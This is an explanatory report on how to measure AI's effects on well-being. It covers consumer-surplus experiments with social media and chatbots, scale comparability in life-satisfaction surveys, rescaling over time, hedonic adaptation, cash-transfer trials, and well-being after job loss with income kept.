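On the standard measure, TikTok gives these students an average surplus of $55. Compared with no one having TikTok, the average surplus is minus $24. The $79 difference is a student's loss from being left out while others keep using it. When the researchers asked people who wanted a world without the platform why they still used it, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

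Students might have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies, or a feeling that other people spend too long on their phones. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation and map apps, where being the only person without one should be no worse than nobody having one. The value fell when everybody was to lose the apps together, so such attitudes may explain part of the result for social media. But the value stayed large and positive, which shows that the design doesn't make every popular product look like a trap.

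The students also had to imagine a mass deactivation that would happen only if two-thirds of their university signed up. Students asked about Instagram put the chance of that at about 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely gave the platform an even lower value. A bigger limitation is that only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and people willing to give up TikTok are probably less fond of it than most.

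The Facebook and TikTok results don't fully agree. The people paid to leave Facebook left while their friends stayed, so missing out should have hurt, yet they felt slightly better. Students on TikTok in 2023 may have had more to lose than Facebook users in 2018. Or people may fear being left out more than they suffer from it, as Bursztyn and colleagues allow. If so, part of the $79 reflects people overestimating how much they would suffer, and a few weeks off the platform would be enough to correct that mistake.

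### How to tell whether AI services are similar

A chatbot has no feed of friends' posts, and its most common use in the American survey was looking for information, which 83 percent of users did. It therefore seems closer to a map than to TikTok. Someone who uses it to understand a letter from the hospital loses nothing when a neighbour does the same.

Other uses are more competitive. Suppose a graduate polishes her job applications with AI. If only she stopped, her applications would look worse than everybody else's, so she might demand $200 to go without AI for a month. If all the other applicants stopped too, she might give it up for nothing. The same could be true of students whose classmates use AI for essays, or of staff whose managers expect more from everyone once AI is available. Almost half of the users in the March 2026 survey used AI for work, and they valued it more than other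 users did. The survey asked only how much money people would want in return for giving up AI themselves, so the $172 billion may include some value that comes only from keeping up with others.

Researchers could test whether the published surplus is a fair estimate of AI's benefit by repeating the three-part experiment in a university course or a large firm. If people wanted about as much money to lose AI together as to lose it alone, the estimate would be fair. If they were willing to pay for everyone to stop using AI, the estimate would be badly wrong for the uses tested. The results would probably differ between tasks, so the experiment should switch off help with job applications separately from help with medical questions.

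To test for habit, researchers could ask people today to value chatbot access for a month that starts tomorrow and for a month that starts in the spring. Someone who demands $100 to stop tomorrow but would accept $10 to stop in the spring may want help cutting down. Researchers would then need to have randomly chosen users go without the chatbot, as in the Facebook experiment, and value it again afterwards. Researchers have begun to track well-being in chatbot trials, but to test the money values they would need both well-being reports and valuations from the same people. They would also need to ask about more than mood. If people who lost their chatbot felt calmer but could no longer deal with their landlord or follow their course, a diary of feelings would show a gain, while the payment they demanded would rightly show a loss.

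## Can answers on a 0 to 10 scale be added up and compared?

Averaging people's life satisfaction scores assumes that moving from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as moving from 7 to 8, that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and that a 7 today means what a 7 meant in 1990. Nobody can check these assumptions directly, because a step on the scale has no unit like a kilogram or a metre. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists at one time effectively gave up on measuring and comparing feelings. Their interest returned in the 1970s, along with doubts about whether feelings can be measured and compared.

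### Are the steps equal?

In a hypothetical town A, AI has changed little and everyone answers 6. In town B, it has put half the people out of good jobs and made life much easier for the rest, so half answer 3 and half answer 8. The average is 6 in A and 5.5 in B, so A ranks higher. But perhaps the steps from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8 are each three times as large as the other steps, because people are reluctant to give high numbers. An 8 is then worth 12, and the same answers put B ahead, with an average of (3 + 12) ÷ 2 = 7.5 against A's 6.

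Bond and Lang (2019) challenged happiness research in general in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. They showed that researchers can use answers such as "very happy" or "not too happy" to tell which of two groups is happier on average only under strict conditions that real data are unlikely ever to meet. None of the nine prominent areas of happiness research they checked met those conditions.

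Some rankings are safer than others, though. To find out which, count the share of each town at or above each step.

| | 3 or above | 4, 5 or 6 or above | 7 or 8 or above | 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Town B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A's lead over B is the sum, over all the steps, of each step's size times the difference between the shares of A and B that reach it. With steps of size 1, the lead is (3 × 0.5) − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5. If the steps up to 7 and 8 have size 3 instead, it is (3 × 0.5) − (2 × 3 × 0.5) = −1.5. The ranking can flip because A is ahead at some steps and behind at others. If the half of B that answered 8 had answered 6, the share of A reaching each step would be at least as large as B's, and stretching the steps could not put B ahead.

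This rule assumes that people who choose the same number are equally satisfied. Bond and Lang don't make this assumption, which is one reason their conditions are so hard to meet. In practice, the assumption seems to matter little. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, got nearly identical results when they measured life satisfaction in whole numbers and on a continuous scale.

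### How much stretching is realistic?

In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied to Bond and Lang that stretching a scale in a way that could reverse a finding may imply that people use the scale very oddly. They argued that people treat the steps as roughly equal, which some older evidence supports. When the economist Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people which ages go with five labels from "young" to "old", respondents divided the lifespan into equal spans of about 15 years. The relationship between people's satisfaction with a job or home and how likely they are to leave it is also close to a straight line.

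Kaiser and Lepinteur score how uneven the steps are by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its largest possible value. The score is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 British and American adults to rate their lives and then place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, so that the gaps showed how respondents had understood the scale. The numbers started in random positions so that the layout wouldn't suggest an answer.

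The average score was about 0.17. Around 36 percent of people said they wanted perfectly equal steps, about another third scored below 0.2, and very few scored above 0.5. Because people may not know how they use a scale, the researchers also tested this indirectly, by having people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and comparing the ratings with their height in centimetres. This gave a score of about 0.14, but it only helps if people use numbers for height and happiness in the same way.

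The stretch that put town B ahead has a score of about 0.19, which is a little above average but quite believable. A much milder stretch, with a score of 0.05, would make the towns' averages equal. The ranking is fragile because the averages are close and the two towns' answers are spread so differently. Answers could show the same pattern if AI helped many people and badly hurt many others.

To see how often this happens in real research, Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers. They could reverse the direction of about 60 percent of them if they allowed stretches of any size, and about 25 percent if they allowed only realistic ones. Most of these estimates are for background variables that the papers never discuss, and many are close to zero, where a change of sign means little. Hardly any of the papers' statistically significant main findings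 changed direction under a realistic stretch, though those that had only just reached significance often lost it. Estimates from natural experiments and randomised trials were harder to reverse than others.

Anyone who rejects happiness research because stretching the answer scale can reverse its findings would also have to reject research on trust and attitudes to risk. In the five leading economics journals, some way of stretching the scale could reverse 41 percent of the estimates about well-being, compared with 56 percent for attitudes to risk and 58 percent for trust.

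The size of an effect is much less certain than its direction. Across nine studies, unemployment lowered well-being by about 2.4 times as much as one unit of log income raised it. Stretching the scale in realistic ways can move that ratio anywhere between 2 and 5. In a separate analysis of 1.2 million answers to Gallup's American poll, no stretch could remove the link between unemployment and lower ratings. But the extra income needed to compensate someone on $54,000 a year for being unemployed could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 a year. Any estimate of how many AI job losses would cancel out the well-being gain from a given rise in GDP depends on this ratio, so it should come with a wide range.

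Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing medians, since stretching the scale can't change which of two medians is higher. But a median doesn't show how badly off the people at the bottom are. Burger and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers should look at the whole distribution of answers, because a policy that raises the average may favour the wrong group.

### Do people use the scale alike?

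Even if the steps were equal for each person, I might answer 7 where you would answer 5 for the same level of satisfaction. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at length about how they choose their answers, and ended up doubting both that the steps are equal and that different people's numbers can be compared.

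Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that many people use only a few numbers on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10, and that this habit is more common among people with less education and, to a lesser extent, lower incomes. It has led researchers to underestimate how much income matters for life satisfaction. It also helps explain why education has long seemed to do little for satisfaction, or even to lower it, once researchers account for income.

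Researchers can try to detect such differences by asking everyone to rate the life of the same imaginary person, using a short description called an anchoring vignette. Suppose Maria is 45, with a steady but dull job, two healthy children and a bad back. If people in one country give her life a 7 and people in another give it a 5, the second group may just be rating more strictly, and a researcher can raise their ratings of their own lives to match. But people may picture Maria differently. Someone who has a bad back knows what it is like, and may think she is worse off than a healthy person does. Their ratings then differ because they disagree about Maria's life, not because they use the scale differently.

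Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, looked for questions with less room for interpretation. Their calibration questions have the same objective answer for everyone, such as how bright a patch of light is. Take two invented people, Ana and Tom. Ana rates a dim patch 2 and a bright one 8, while Tom rates them 4 and 7. If both see the same light, the relationship between their scales is

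Tom's number = 3 + 0.5 × Ana's number.

Tom starts higher and uses a narrower range of answers. If he later rates his life 5 and Ana rates hers 4, they are equally satisfied, although a simple comparison would suggest Tom is more satisfied.

Benjamin and colleagues put questions of this sort to about 3,350 people. They found large differences in how people used the scale, which correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed the results of some standard comparisons. The method assumes that people rate their lives the same way they rate brightness, but someone who gives cautious ratings for brightness may give effusive ones for life. Kaiser (2026), in comments on the paper, lists four assumptions behind the method. One is that each person's scale is a shifted and evenly stretched copy of anyone else's, which is false for people who only ever answer 0,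 5 or 10.

Differences in how people use the scale don't always cancel out in large groups, because they follow demographic patterns. Suppose chatbot users are younger and better educated than non-users, and rate their satisfaction half a point higher. Part of that gap could come from how young graduates use the scale. Following the same people over time solves this problem only if each person keeps using the scale in the same way.

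### Does the meaning of a number drift?

The top of Gallup's ladder is "the best possible life for you". For a woman in 1959, that might have meant a house with a washing machine and children who survived measles. Her granddaughter takes both for granted. If both women answer 7, the granddaughter may still be more satisfied, because she expects more of a life before she rates it a 7. Researchers call this rescaling. It differs from adaptation, in which the satisfaction itself fades.

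The relationship can be written as

reported satisfaction = (actual satisfaction − shift) ÷ stretch.

If the best possible life improves by 10 percent and the worst stays where it was, the scale stretches by a factor of 1.1, and someone who is at 8 on the old scale now reports 7.3. If the whole scale moves up by two points, the same person reports a 6. Rescaling could therefore produce the Easterlin paradox even if growth did make people happier, because satisfaction and standards would rise together and the average answer would stay flat. Adaptation would also keep the average flat, so researchers can't tell the two apart from ordinary survey answers.

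People's memories might show whether they have changed how they use the scale. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, used old American surveys that asked people where they stood on the ladder now and five years earlier. The average answer rose by 0.23, from 6.58 in 1959 to 6.81 in 1964. But in 1964 people put their position five years earlier at 5.92, which is 0.66 lower than the 1959 answers. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of this gap to poor memory and the other 0.54 to rescaling. Adding the 0.54 back gives them a rise of 0.77.

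With this correction repeated up to 2008, American satisfaction roughly doubles if the scale only shifts, and rises about two and a half times if it only stretches. The uncorrected answers show no clear trend within any of the three survey series that make up the data. Real GDP per head nearly tripled over the same period, so on this reading satisfaction rose with income and there is no paradox.

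### Why memory is a doubtful witness

These corrections depend heavily on people's memories. In the version where the scale only shifts, the answers people gave at the time cancel out, so the corrected change is today's rating minus today's memory of five years ago, less 0.12 for bad memory. The doubling since 1959 links nine such comparisons, and it shows that Americans kept believing life had improved.

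They may have been right. But Easterlin's explanation is that people remember having a smaller house and less money and work out how they would feel about that now, rather than recalling how satisfied they were. Someone who was content in the smaller house would then remember being less happy, even without any rescaling.

The memory error of 0.12 is the weakest part of the argument. Prati and Senik estimated it by interviewing 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, reasonably assuming that people's scales change little in that time. They then assume the error is the same over five years. To check this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income bracket from one and two years earlier, and found the same average error for both. But people have little reason to misremember an income bracket in one direction, whereas many like to think their lives keep getting better, and that could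 distort memories more over five years than over two weeks. Across the American surveys, people rated the present an average of 0.74 points above their memory of five years earlier, so a memory error of about that size would eliminate the corrected rise. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found an increase.

People don't always remember the past as worse than they rated it at the time, which counts in favour of using their memories to correct the scores. Ukrainians' average ladder score was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but their memories of 2018 imply a fall of almost two points. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record according to the answers people gave at the time, but a bad one after the correction. It seems more likely that people in a war or a lockdown had lowered their idea of a good life than that they hadn't suffered.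 But war may also make people remember peace as better than it was.

Prati and Senik also found that events such as a new job or a birth explained more of the change in their corrected measure than in ordinary satisfaction scores. This is weaker evidence for the corrected measure than it seems, because people in their British data reported the year's events and their memory of the previous year in the same interview. Someone who had just become a parent could hardly avoid judging both years with that in mind.

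Many people think their own standards change over time. Of 1,627 Americans, 42 percent said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years before, 20 percent said it was lower, and the rest saw no change.

In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2021) compared British people's satisfaction scores with their recollections of whether they had become more or less satisfied over the past year. He found that events usually push people's standards in the same direction as their satisfaction, most strongly for unemployment and widowhood. People who lose their jobs seem to lower their standards, so the usual estimates probably understate the harm of unemployment.

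An earlier paper by Prati and Senik, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), pointed the other way. It studied more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France, and found that people tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved. But when Germans chose which of nine pictures best matched the path of their satisfaction over the years, such as flat, rising, or up and then down, their choices fitted their past answers strikingly well. A contributor to *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, an online discussion, took this as evidence against rescaling, because if people had rescaled, errors of memory and changes of scale would have had to cancel out by luck. That is a fair point about the general shape of people's lives, but it is weaker against a slow drift over half a century, which would barely alter the shape of any one person's path.

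### Tests that don't need memories

If each point on the scale now covers a wider range of satisfaction, the same misfortune should lower people's answers by fewer points than it used to. Harrison tested this in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (2025), using about 650,000 observations from a German survey that follows the same people over time. He measured how much satisfaction changed after unemployment, the death of a spouse and three kinds of change in a relationship. The average effect shrank by about 35 percent between 1991 and 2022. This is almost exactly the drop we would expect if each point now covered 50 percent more satisfaction than before, because a loss once reported as one point would now be reported as two-thirds of a point.

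But the events may have changed instead. Separation carries less stigma than it did, and unemployed people can now search for jobs from home. Harrison adjusted for people's ages and for how common each event was in their region and age group, which accounts for some of these changes but surely not all.

Harrison has also published a test with a less hopeful title, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*. He reasoned that if people had become both happier and stricter in their scoring, an answer of 4 would now describe a more bearable life than before, so low scores should predict less well who leaves a job or a partner. The link between low scores and leaving hadn't weakened and had perhaps grown stronger. Readers objected that if the scale had stretched, each point would cover a larger real difference, which could strengthen the link. Harrison came to see the result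 as weak evidence against a shift in the scale and no evidence against a stretch. If that is right, his two tests are compatible.

Rescaling probably happens, but nobody knows how large it is. Prati and Senik call both the flat line and their own corrected line "implausibly extreme" and expect the truth to lie in between. The gain since the 1950s could therefore be anywhere from modest to very large.

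### If AI changes the best possible life

AI could raise people's standards faster than washing machines did. Suppose that over twenty years it cures several common diseases and shortens the working week, and that average satisfaction really rises from 7 to 8.4. If people's idea of the best possible life has also risen by a fifth, they will report 8.4 ÷ 1.2 = 7, and the surveys will show no change. Surveys could also show a fall that didn't happen. Films and adverts showing the lives that AI makes possible for a few might raise everyone's standards by a tenth without improving most people's lives, and an unchanged 7 would then appear as 6.4. And if AI took away people's work and they learned to expect less, a real loss might not show up in the scores, as seems to have happened in Ukraine.

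Comparisons of one country's average over decades are therefore the least reliable, yet people will use them to judge whether AI made life better. Comparing a country that adopted AI early with one that didn't is little better, because the standards people use to rate their lives may have changed in different ways in the two countries. Large changes over a year or two are easier to trust, unless something like a war or a lockdown happened in between.

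Randomised comparisons made at one time are the most reliable. If researchers give an AI tutor to a random half of 4,000 students and ask all of them about their lives in the same week, strict and lenient raters will be spread evenly across both halves. Any change in how people used the scale over the previous twenty years will affect both halves equally. If the scale has stretched by a fifth since an earlier trial, so that each point covers a larger improvement, a true gain of 0.3 will appear as a smaller gain of 0.25. Comparing that figure with the earlier trial's could mislead researchers, because the same tutor would seem to have become less useful.

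Randomisation can't correct for a treatment that changes how people use the scale. A tutor might show a girl that she could become an engineer, and so raise her idea of the best possible life along with her satisfaction. A trial of the tutoring would then understate how much she benefited. The experiment that paid Americans to leave Facebook in 2018 has the reverse problem. People who no longer saw their friends' holidays may have become more satisfied, or they may just have rated their own lives less harshly. Asking both groups to rate a few vignettes as well would give some idea of which happened.

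## Do people get used to gains and losses?

Well-being can return toward its earlier level after a change, even when people keep using the scale in the same way. A pay rise that delights someone in March may feel ordinary by Christmas. If people always adapted completely, AI could make them richer or put them out of work without changing how satisfied they were a few years later.

### The set point and the treadmill

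The idea that people get used to gains and losses began in research on perception. Someone who loads lorries all week finds a suitcase light, because people judge a weight against those they have lifted before. In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this idea to happiness (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018, *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*). They argued that people are on a "hedonic treadmill", where each good experience raises the standard for the next, so they must keep finding new pleasures just to stay as happy as they are. If Brickman and Campbell were right, no policy could make a population happier for long.

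According to the original theory, everybody returns to a neutral state, which doesn't fit the data. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) analysed a German survey in which just over 70 percent of answers were 7 or higher on a 0 to 10 scale. In later versions of the theory, each person has their own set point, fixed largely by their genes. In 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated from studies of twins that genes explain about 80 percent of the differences between people in the stable part of their happiness. For well-being measured at a single time, the average estimate is only 30 to 40 percent.

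These percentages describe why people differ from one another and set no limit on how much everyone can change. Height is also highly heritable, yet populations grew much taller once they ate better. When researchers followed people for many years, most had fairly stable life satisfaction, but about one in five had a large and lasting rise or fall.

### What the 1978 study found

The most famous evidence for the treadmill comes from a study that Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published in 1978. They compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 people who had experienced neither. The winners were not significantly happier than this comparison group. On average, the accident victims rated their happiness above the middle of the scale, which surprised the researchers.

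The accident victims in the study were clearly less happy than the comparison group, by about 0.75 standard deviations, which is a large gap. The study did not find that winning a fortune and losing the use of your legs leave people equally happy in the end, though people often retell it that way. With 22 people in each group, a comparison will also usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, or 1.2 points on a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. Even at the slope of 0.57 that Oparina and colleagues found across the world's population, a prize would have to multiply someone's income about eightfold to have an effect that large.

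The researchers also questioned everyone only once, after the event, so they couldn't know how happy the winners or the accident victims had been before it. Measuring whether a feeling fades requires asking the same people repeatedly.

### Following the same people for years

Clark and colleagues did this with 20 annual rounds of the German survey. They compared each person's life satisfaction after an event with the same person's answers at other times, and adjusted for things like income and health. The table shows the effects in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

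| Event | First year | Third year | After five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, men | +0.31 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Death of a spouse, men | −1.02 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| Death of a spouse, women | −1.02 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| Unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.15 |

The marriage figures cover people who stayed married, and the unemployment figures cover people who stayed unemployed. On average, the lift from marriage was gone by the third year, though that average hides differences between people. Replication Index (2026), a psychology blog, objects that the treadmill theory can't explain couples who are still happy together after fifty years.

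Men who stayed unemployed hardly adapted at all. The table understates their loss because it compares them with men outside the labour force, such as retirees. Employed men scored 0.23 points higher than that group, so the gap between having a job and having just lost one was about one point. The evidence for women is too thin to interpret beyond four years. The last figure is based on 33 observations, and its margin of error includes both a full recovery and a loss larger than the original one. Chan and colleagues reviewed many studies and report that the harm grows the longer people are out of work.

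The widowhood figures are more hopeful, but researchers disagree about them. In *Adaptation and the set-point model of subjective well-being* (2007), the psychologist Richard Lucas concluded that widowhood, divorce, unemployment and disability all bring lasting changes. A year later, he, Clark and their co-authors found full adaptation to both widowhood and divorce.

Part of the explanation may be that life satisfaction had already fallen before the event. Women's life satisfaction was 0.53 points below normal in the year before their husbands died, presumably because many of the husbands were ill. Men who later divorced were unhappy for at least four years beforehand. Clark and colleagues include those bad years in the normal level when they estimate adaptation, which makes the later years look better. A widow who is back to "normal" on this measure may still be less satisfied than she was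 when her husband was well.

Whether people appear to get used to disability also depends on the method. Lucas followed 679 people in one national survey for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in another survey for a shorter time. He found no real recovery in their life satisfaction. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee applied a different statistical method to one of those surveys and found a considerable recovery.

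### When money arrives by chance

Income is harder to study than widowhood, because people who get a pay rise have often changed jobs or worked harder for it. Lotteries avoid this problem. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who hadn't won large prizes, and the gain showed no sign of fading. Satisfaction with their finances seemed to explain much of the gain. The effects on happiness and mental health were weaker, so *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, Stockholm University's summary of the result, says the winners were not necessarily happier.

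A large American trial of regular payments had a less encouraging result. OpenResearch, a non-profit, studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A randomly chosen 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest received $50 a month. The larger payments equalled about 40 percent of an average participant's household income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that life satisfaction, satisfaction with particular parts of life and daily feelings all improved in the first year. The gains were smaller and no longer significant in the second year, and by the end the estimates were slightly below zero. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), the same team found large but short-lived improvements in stress and in whether people had enough to eat.

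Adaptation is the most obvious of several possible explanations. Eva Vivalt, one of the researchers, lists others in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*. Participants may have expected the money to change their lives more than it did. Incomes rose in both groups during the trial, so $1,000 became a smaller boost. Some people stopped working and then found it harder than expected to get another job. The first year coincided with the worst of the pandemic, when cash may have mattered more. Rescaling could also have played a part.

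The expected lasting effect was also small. The payments raised household income by about 27 percent, after accounting for the fall in earnings once they began. With a slope of 0.4, that predicts a gain of only 0.1 points, which is hard to detect even with 3,000 people. The trial is good evidence that the first year's improvement didn't last, but weaker evidence that the payments had no lasting effect.

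*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results from a trial in Germany. The trial compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who didn't. All of them lived alone when it began. The payments raised general life satisfaction by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and this gain stayed roughly constant over the three years. A combined index of mental health and well-being was still 0.36 standard deviations higher among recipients 18 months after the payments ended, almost the same as during the programme.

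The German payments were more generous, adding between 46 and 110 percent to household income, and each recipient had the money to themselves, whereas the American households had three members on average. The Germans also saved about a third of the money, while the Americans seem to have used nearly all of theirs as it came, by spending more or working less. The Germans' savings would help explain why the benefit outlasted the payments.

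Even so, the German effect is surprisingly large. If the standard deviation is about 2 points, the effect is 0.7 points, while a slope of 0.4 predicts between 0.15 and 0.3. Disappointment among those who missed out can't explain much of the effect, because the fall in their life satisfaction makes up only about a fifth of it. With 107 recipients, some of the rest may be due to chance.

One German result does look like adaptation. Satisfaction with income rose by 0.68 standard deviations in the first six months, but the gain had shrunk to 0.35 by the end of the programme, although the payments hadn't changed. People apparently got used to the money, but not to better sleep or more time with friends.

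### Separating habit from comparison

Extra income can also lose its effect through social comparison, which is Easterlin's explanation for his paradox. Comparison differs from adaptation because it doesn't depend on time. A nurse whose pay goes up by 5 percent may be disappointed the same day if she learns that everyone else on the ward got 10. A simple model separates the two:

satisfaction = b × ln(own income) − a × ln(own income last year) − c × ln(average income).

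Here *b* is the immediate effect of a person's income on their satisfaction, *a* is how strongly they compare that income with what they had last year, and *c* is how strongly they compare it with what others have. Everything else in life is held constant. Suppose *b* is 0.6, *a* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3. If one person's income doubles, their satisfaction rises by 0.6 × ln(2) = 0.42. A year later, last year's income has doubled too, which lowers satisfaction by 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.14 and leaves a gain of 0.28.

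| What happens | Change at first | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| One person's income doubles | +0.42 | +0.28 |
| Everyone's income doubles | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| Everyone's income doubles except one person's | −0.21 for that person | −0.21 for that person |

The last row matters for AI because it describes someone whose pay stays the same while the country gets rich. In this model, that person loses 0.21 points and never gets used to the loss.

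The coefficients are illustrative, but they can be compared with real estimates. Two people in the same country face the same average income, so when incomes are steady, the slope between them is *b* − *a*, or 0.4. This matches what Oparina and colleagues found for similar people in the same country. When the whole country grows, the long-run slope is *b* − *a* − *c*, or 0.1, which is about what Easterlin and O'Connor's results from the World Values Survey imply. The argument over the Easterlin paradox is largely about *c*. Oparina and colleagues found a slope of 0.62 for countries over time, which, taken literally, makes *c* about −0.2, meaning people become more satisfied when others get richer. This could happen if richer neighbours pay for better hospitals. For high-income countries, the margin of error is so wide that *c* could be almost anything.

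Estimates of adaptation vary just as much. In the model, a third of the initial gain fades (a ÷ b). The Swedish lottery results suggest that almost none of the gain fades, the American trial suggests that nearly all of it does, and the German figures for satisfaction with income suggest that about half does. A third is only a reasonable guess within that range.

No trial of this kind can measure *c*, because paying 1,000 people doesn't noticeably change a country's average income. If the coefficients were right, a trial that doubled some people's incomes would show a lasting gain of 0.28 points, but doubling everyone's income would produce only a quarter of that gain.

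The model also shows how satisfaction can fall when growth stops, even if nobody becomes poorer. If everyone's income rises by 30 percent a year, the increase over last year's income adds 0.2 × ln(1.3) = 0.05 points to satisfaction as long as this growth continues. If growth then stopped, satisfaction would fall by 0.05 points.

### Is a benefit gone once people are used to it?

Suppose a drug designed with AI restores a deaf woman's hearing. She is overjoyed for months, but after three years she takes it for granted, and her day-to-day feelings are the same as when she was deaf. On an experiential view, where only feelings matter, she is no longer better off, though the happy months still count. On a capability view, she is still better off because she can take a phone call or hear a car behind her, whether or not she thinks about it.

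These views disagree only when the patient's feelings have returned to their level before the drug. Taking health for granted isn't enough, because if the drug had ended daily pain instead, the patient might soon stop feeling grateful, but every hour without pain would still be better than an hour with it.

People who define well-being by preferences will point out that the woman would refuse to become deaf again. Vivalt similarly notes that she knew of nobody in the American trial who had turned down the money. This is good evidence that people wanted the money, but refusing to give something up is weaker evidence of a lasting benefit than it seems. If people adapted completely, with *a* equal to *b*, a pay rise would bring no lasting gain, but losing it would still hurt at first, so they would still have a reason to keep it.

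The capability view seems right about the woman's hearing, since the point of hearing isn't mainly to enjoy having it, but it is less persuasive about a larger television. Adaptation is therefore a better objection to forecasts that AI will bring more luxuries than to forecasts that it will bring cures.

People can also get used to losses. A man who becomes deaf may be as cheerful as ever three years later, and on a view that counts only experience, he is then no longer worse off. Anyone who dismisses AI's benefits because people will get used to them should also dismiss the loss of skills or friends, if people get used to that too. Few critics of AI would accept this conclusion, and Sen's example of Bengali widows is a reason to reject it.

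### When to measure the effects of AI

Researchers need a first measurement from well before the change. In the German survey, men's life satisfaction was already 0.27 points below normal in the year before they became unemployed. If a company announces in January that AI will replace its claims department and a survey begins in June, the "before" scores will already include some of the harm.

The follow-up has to last for years. Vivalt and colleagues say that they might have reached different conclusions if they had stopped after one. How long is long enough depends on how quickly people's standards move. Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein proposed a version of the theory in which the standard shifts gradually:

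new standard = r × latest circumstances + (1 − r) × old standard.

If *r* is 0.5 and the standard replaces last year's income in the model, the gain for the person whose income doubled starts at 0.42 points, falls to 0.35 after one year and 0.31 after two, and approaches 0.28. A one-year study would therefore miss half of the decline.

Short studies can also miss benefits. In the German trial, satisfaction with work barely changed for the first year, then rose, and was about 0.24 standard deviations higher from the end of the second year onwards. People may need time to find a better job or learn a new one. A worker's first six months with an AI tool could combine the pleasure of novelty with the strain of learning to use it, and neither would be a good guide to how the worker feels in the fifth year.

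Unlike a lottery prize, an AI product keeps changing, which makes adaptation harder to measure. If people's satisfaction with a chatbot stays level for two years, they may not have adapted, or they may have adapted to each version just as a better one arrived. Researchers could distinguish these by randomly assigning when people get access. In any given week, people who had used the tool for two years and people who had used it for two months would have the same version, so a difference in how much it helped them would come from their experience with it, including adaptation.

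## What happens to well-being when paid work is lost but income is not?

Some forecasts of advanced AI combine very high output with very little paid work. If governments shared out the proceeds, people could lose their jobs and keep their incomes, but their life satisfaction could still fall. Among men who stay unemployed, life satisfaction hardly recovers, even after researchers adjust for their lower incomes, so lost pay can't be the only cause. With the proceeds shared out, GDP would be higher than ever, and a forecast of life satisfaction based only on income would show no loss.

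No country has yet made most paid work unnecessary. Chan and colleagues, who work for the AI developer Google DeepMind, therefore reviewed research on five groups who live without ordinary jobs or could afford to: unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, spouses who depend on a partner's income, and Gulf state citizens who hold government-provided jobs. They concluded that well-being without ordinary work depends mainly on whether people chose their situation, whether they get a job's non-financial benefits elsewhere, and what their society expects of them. They selected the studies by judgement rather than by a fixed procedure, so the most important ones deserve a closer look.

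### Lower satisfaction, ordinary days

*Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2009) reports 2008 interviews with 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. The interviews used the Day Reconstruction Method, and participants rated eight feelings from 0 to 10.

| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
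| Average net affect over the day | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| U-index | 15% | 17% |
| Household income per month | €2,974 | €888 |

The unemployed were far less satisfied with their lives than the employed but felt about as good through the day, because two effects cancelled out. Unemployed people felt worse during most of the activities that both groups did. While eating, for example, their net affect was 5.0, compared with 6.2 for workers. If workers had felt as bad as the unemployed did in activities outside work, their daily average would have dropped by 0.45. But workers also spent an average of six hours a day at their jobs, where their net affect was 2.7, lower than in any other activity. The unemployed spent more time with friends and watching television, which fully offset how much worse they felt in shared activities. On Sundays, when few people work, the employed felt better.

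Money explains only part of the gap in life satisfaction. At a slope of 0.4 points per unit of log income, the difference in household income predicts a gap of about 0.5 points, but the observed gap was 2.5. The groups also differed in other ways. More than half of the workers had a degree, compared with 14 percent of the unemployed, and people who are less satisfied to begin with may find it harder to get a job. More surprisingly, the unemployed felt as good from day to day as people with over three times their income. If they had kept their pay, they might have had better days than the workers.

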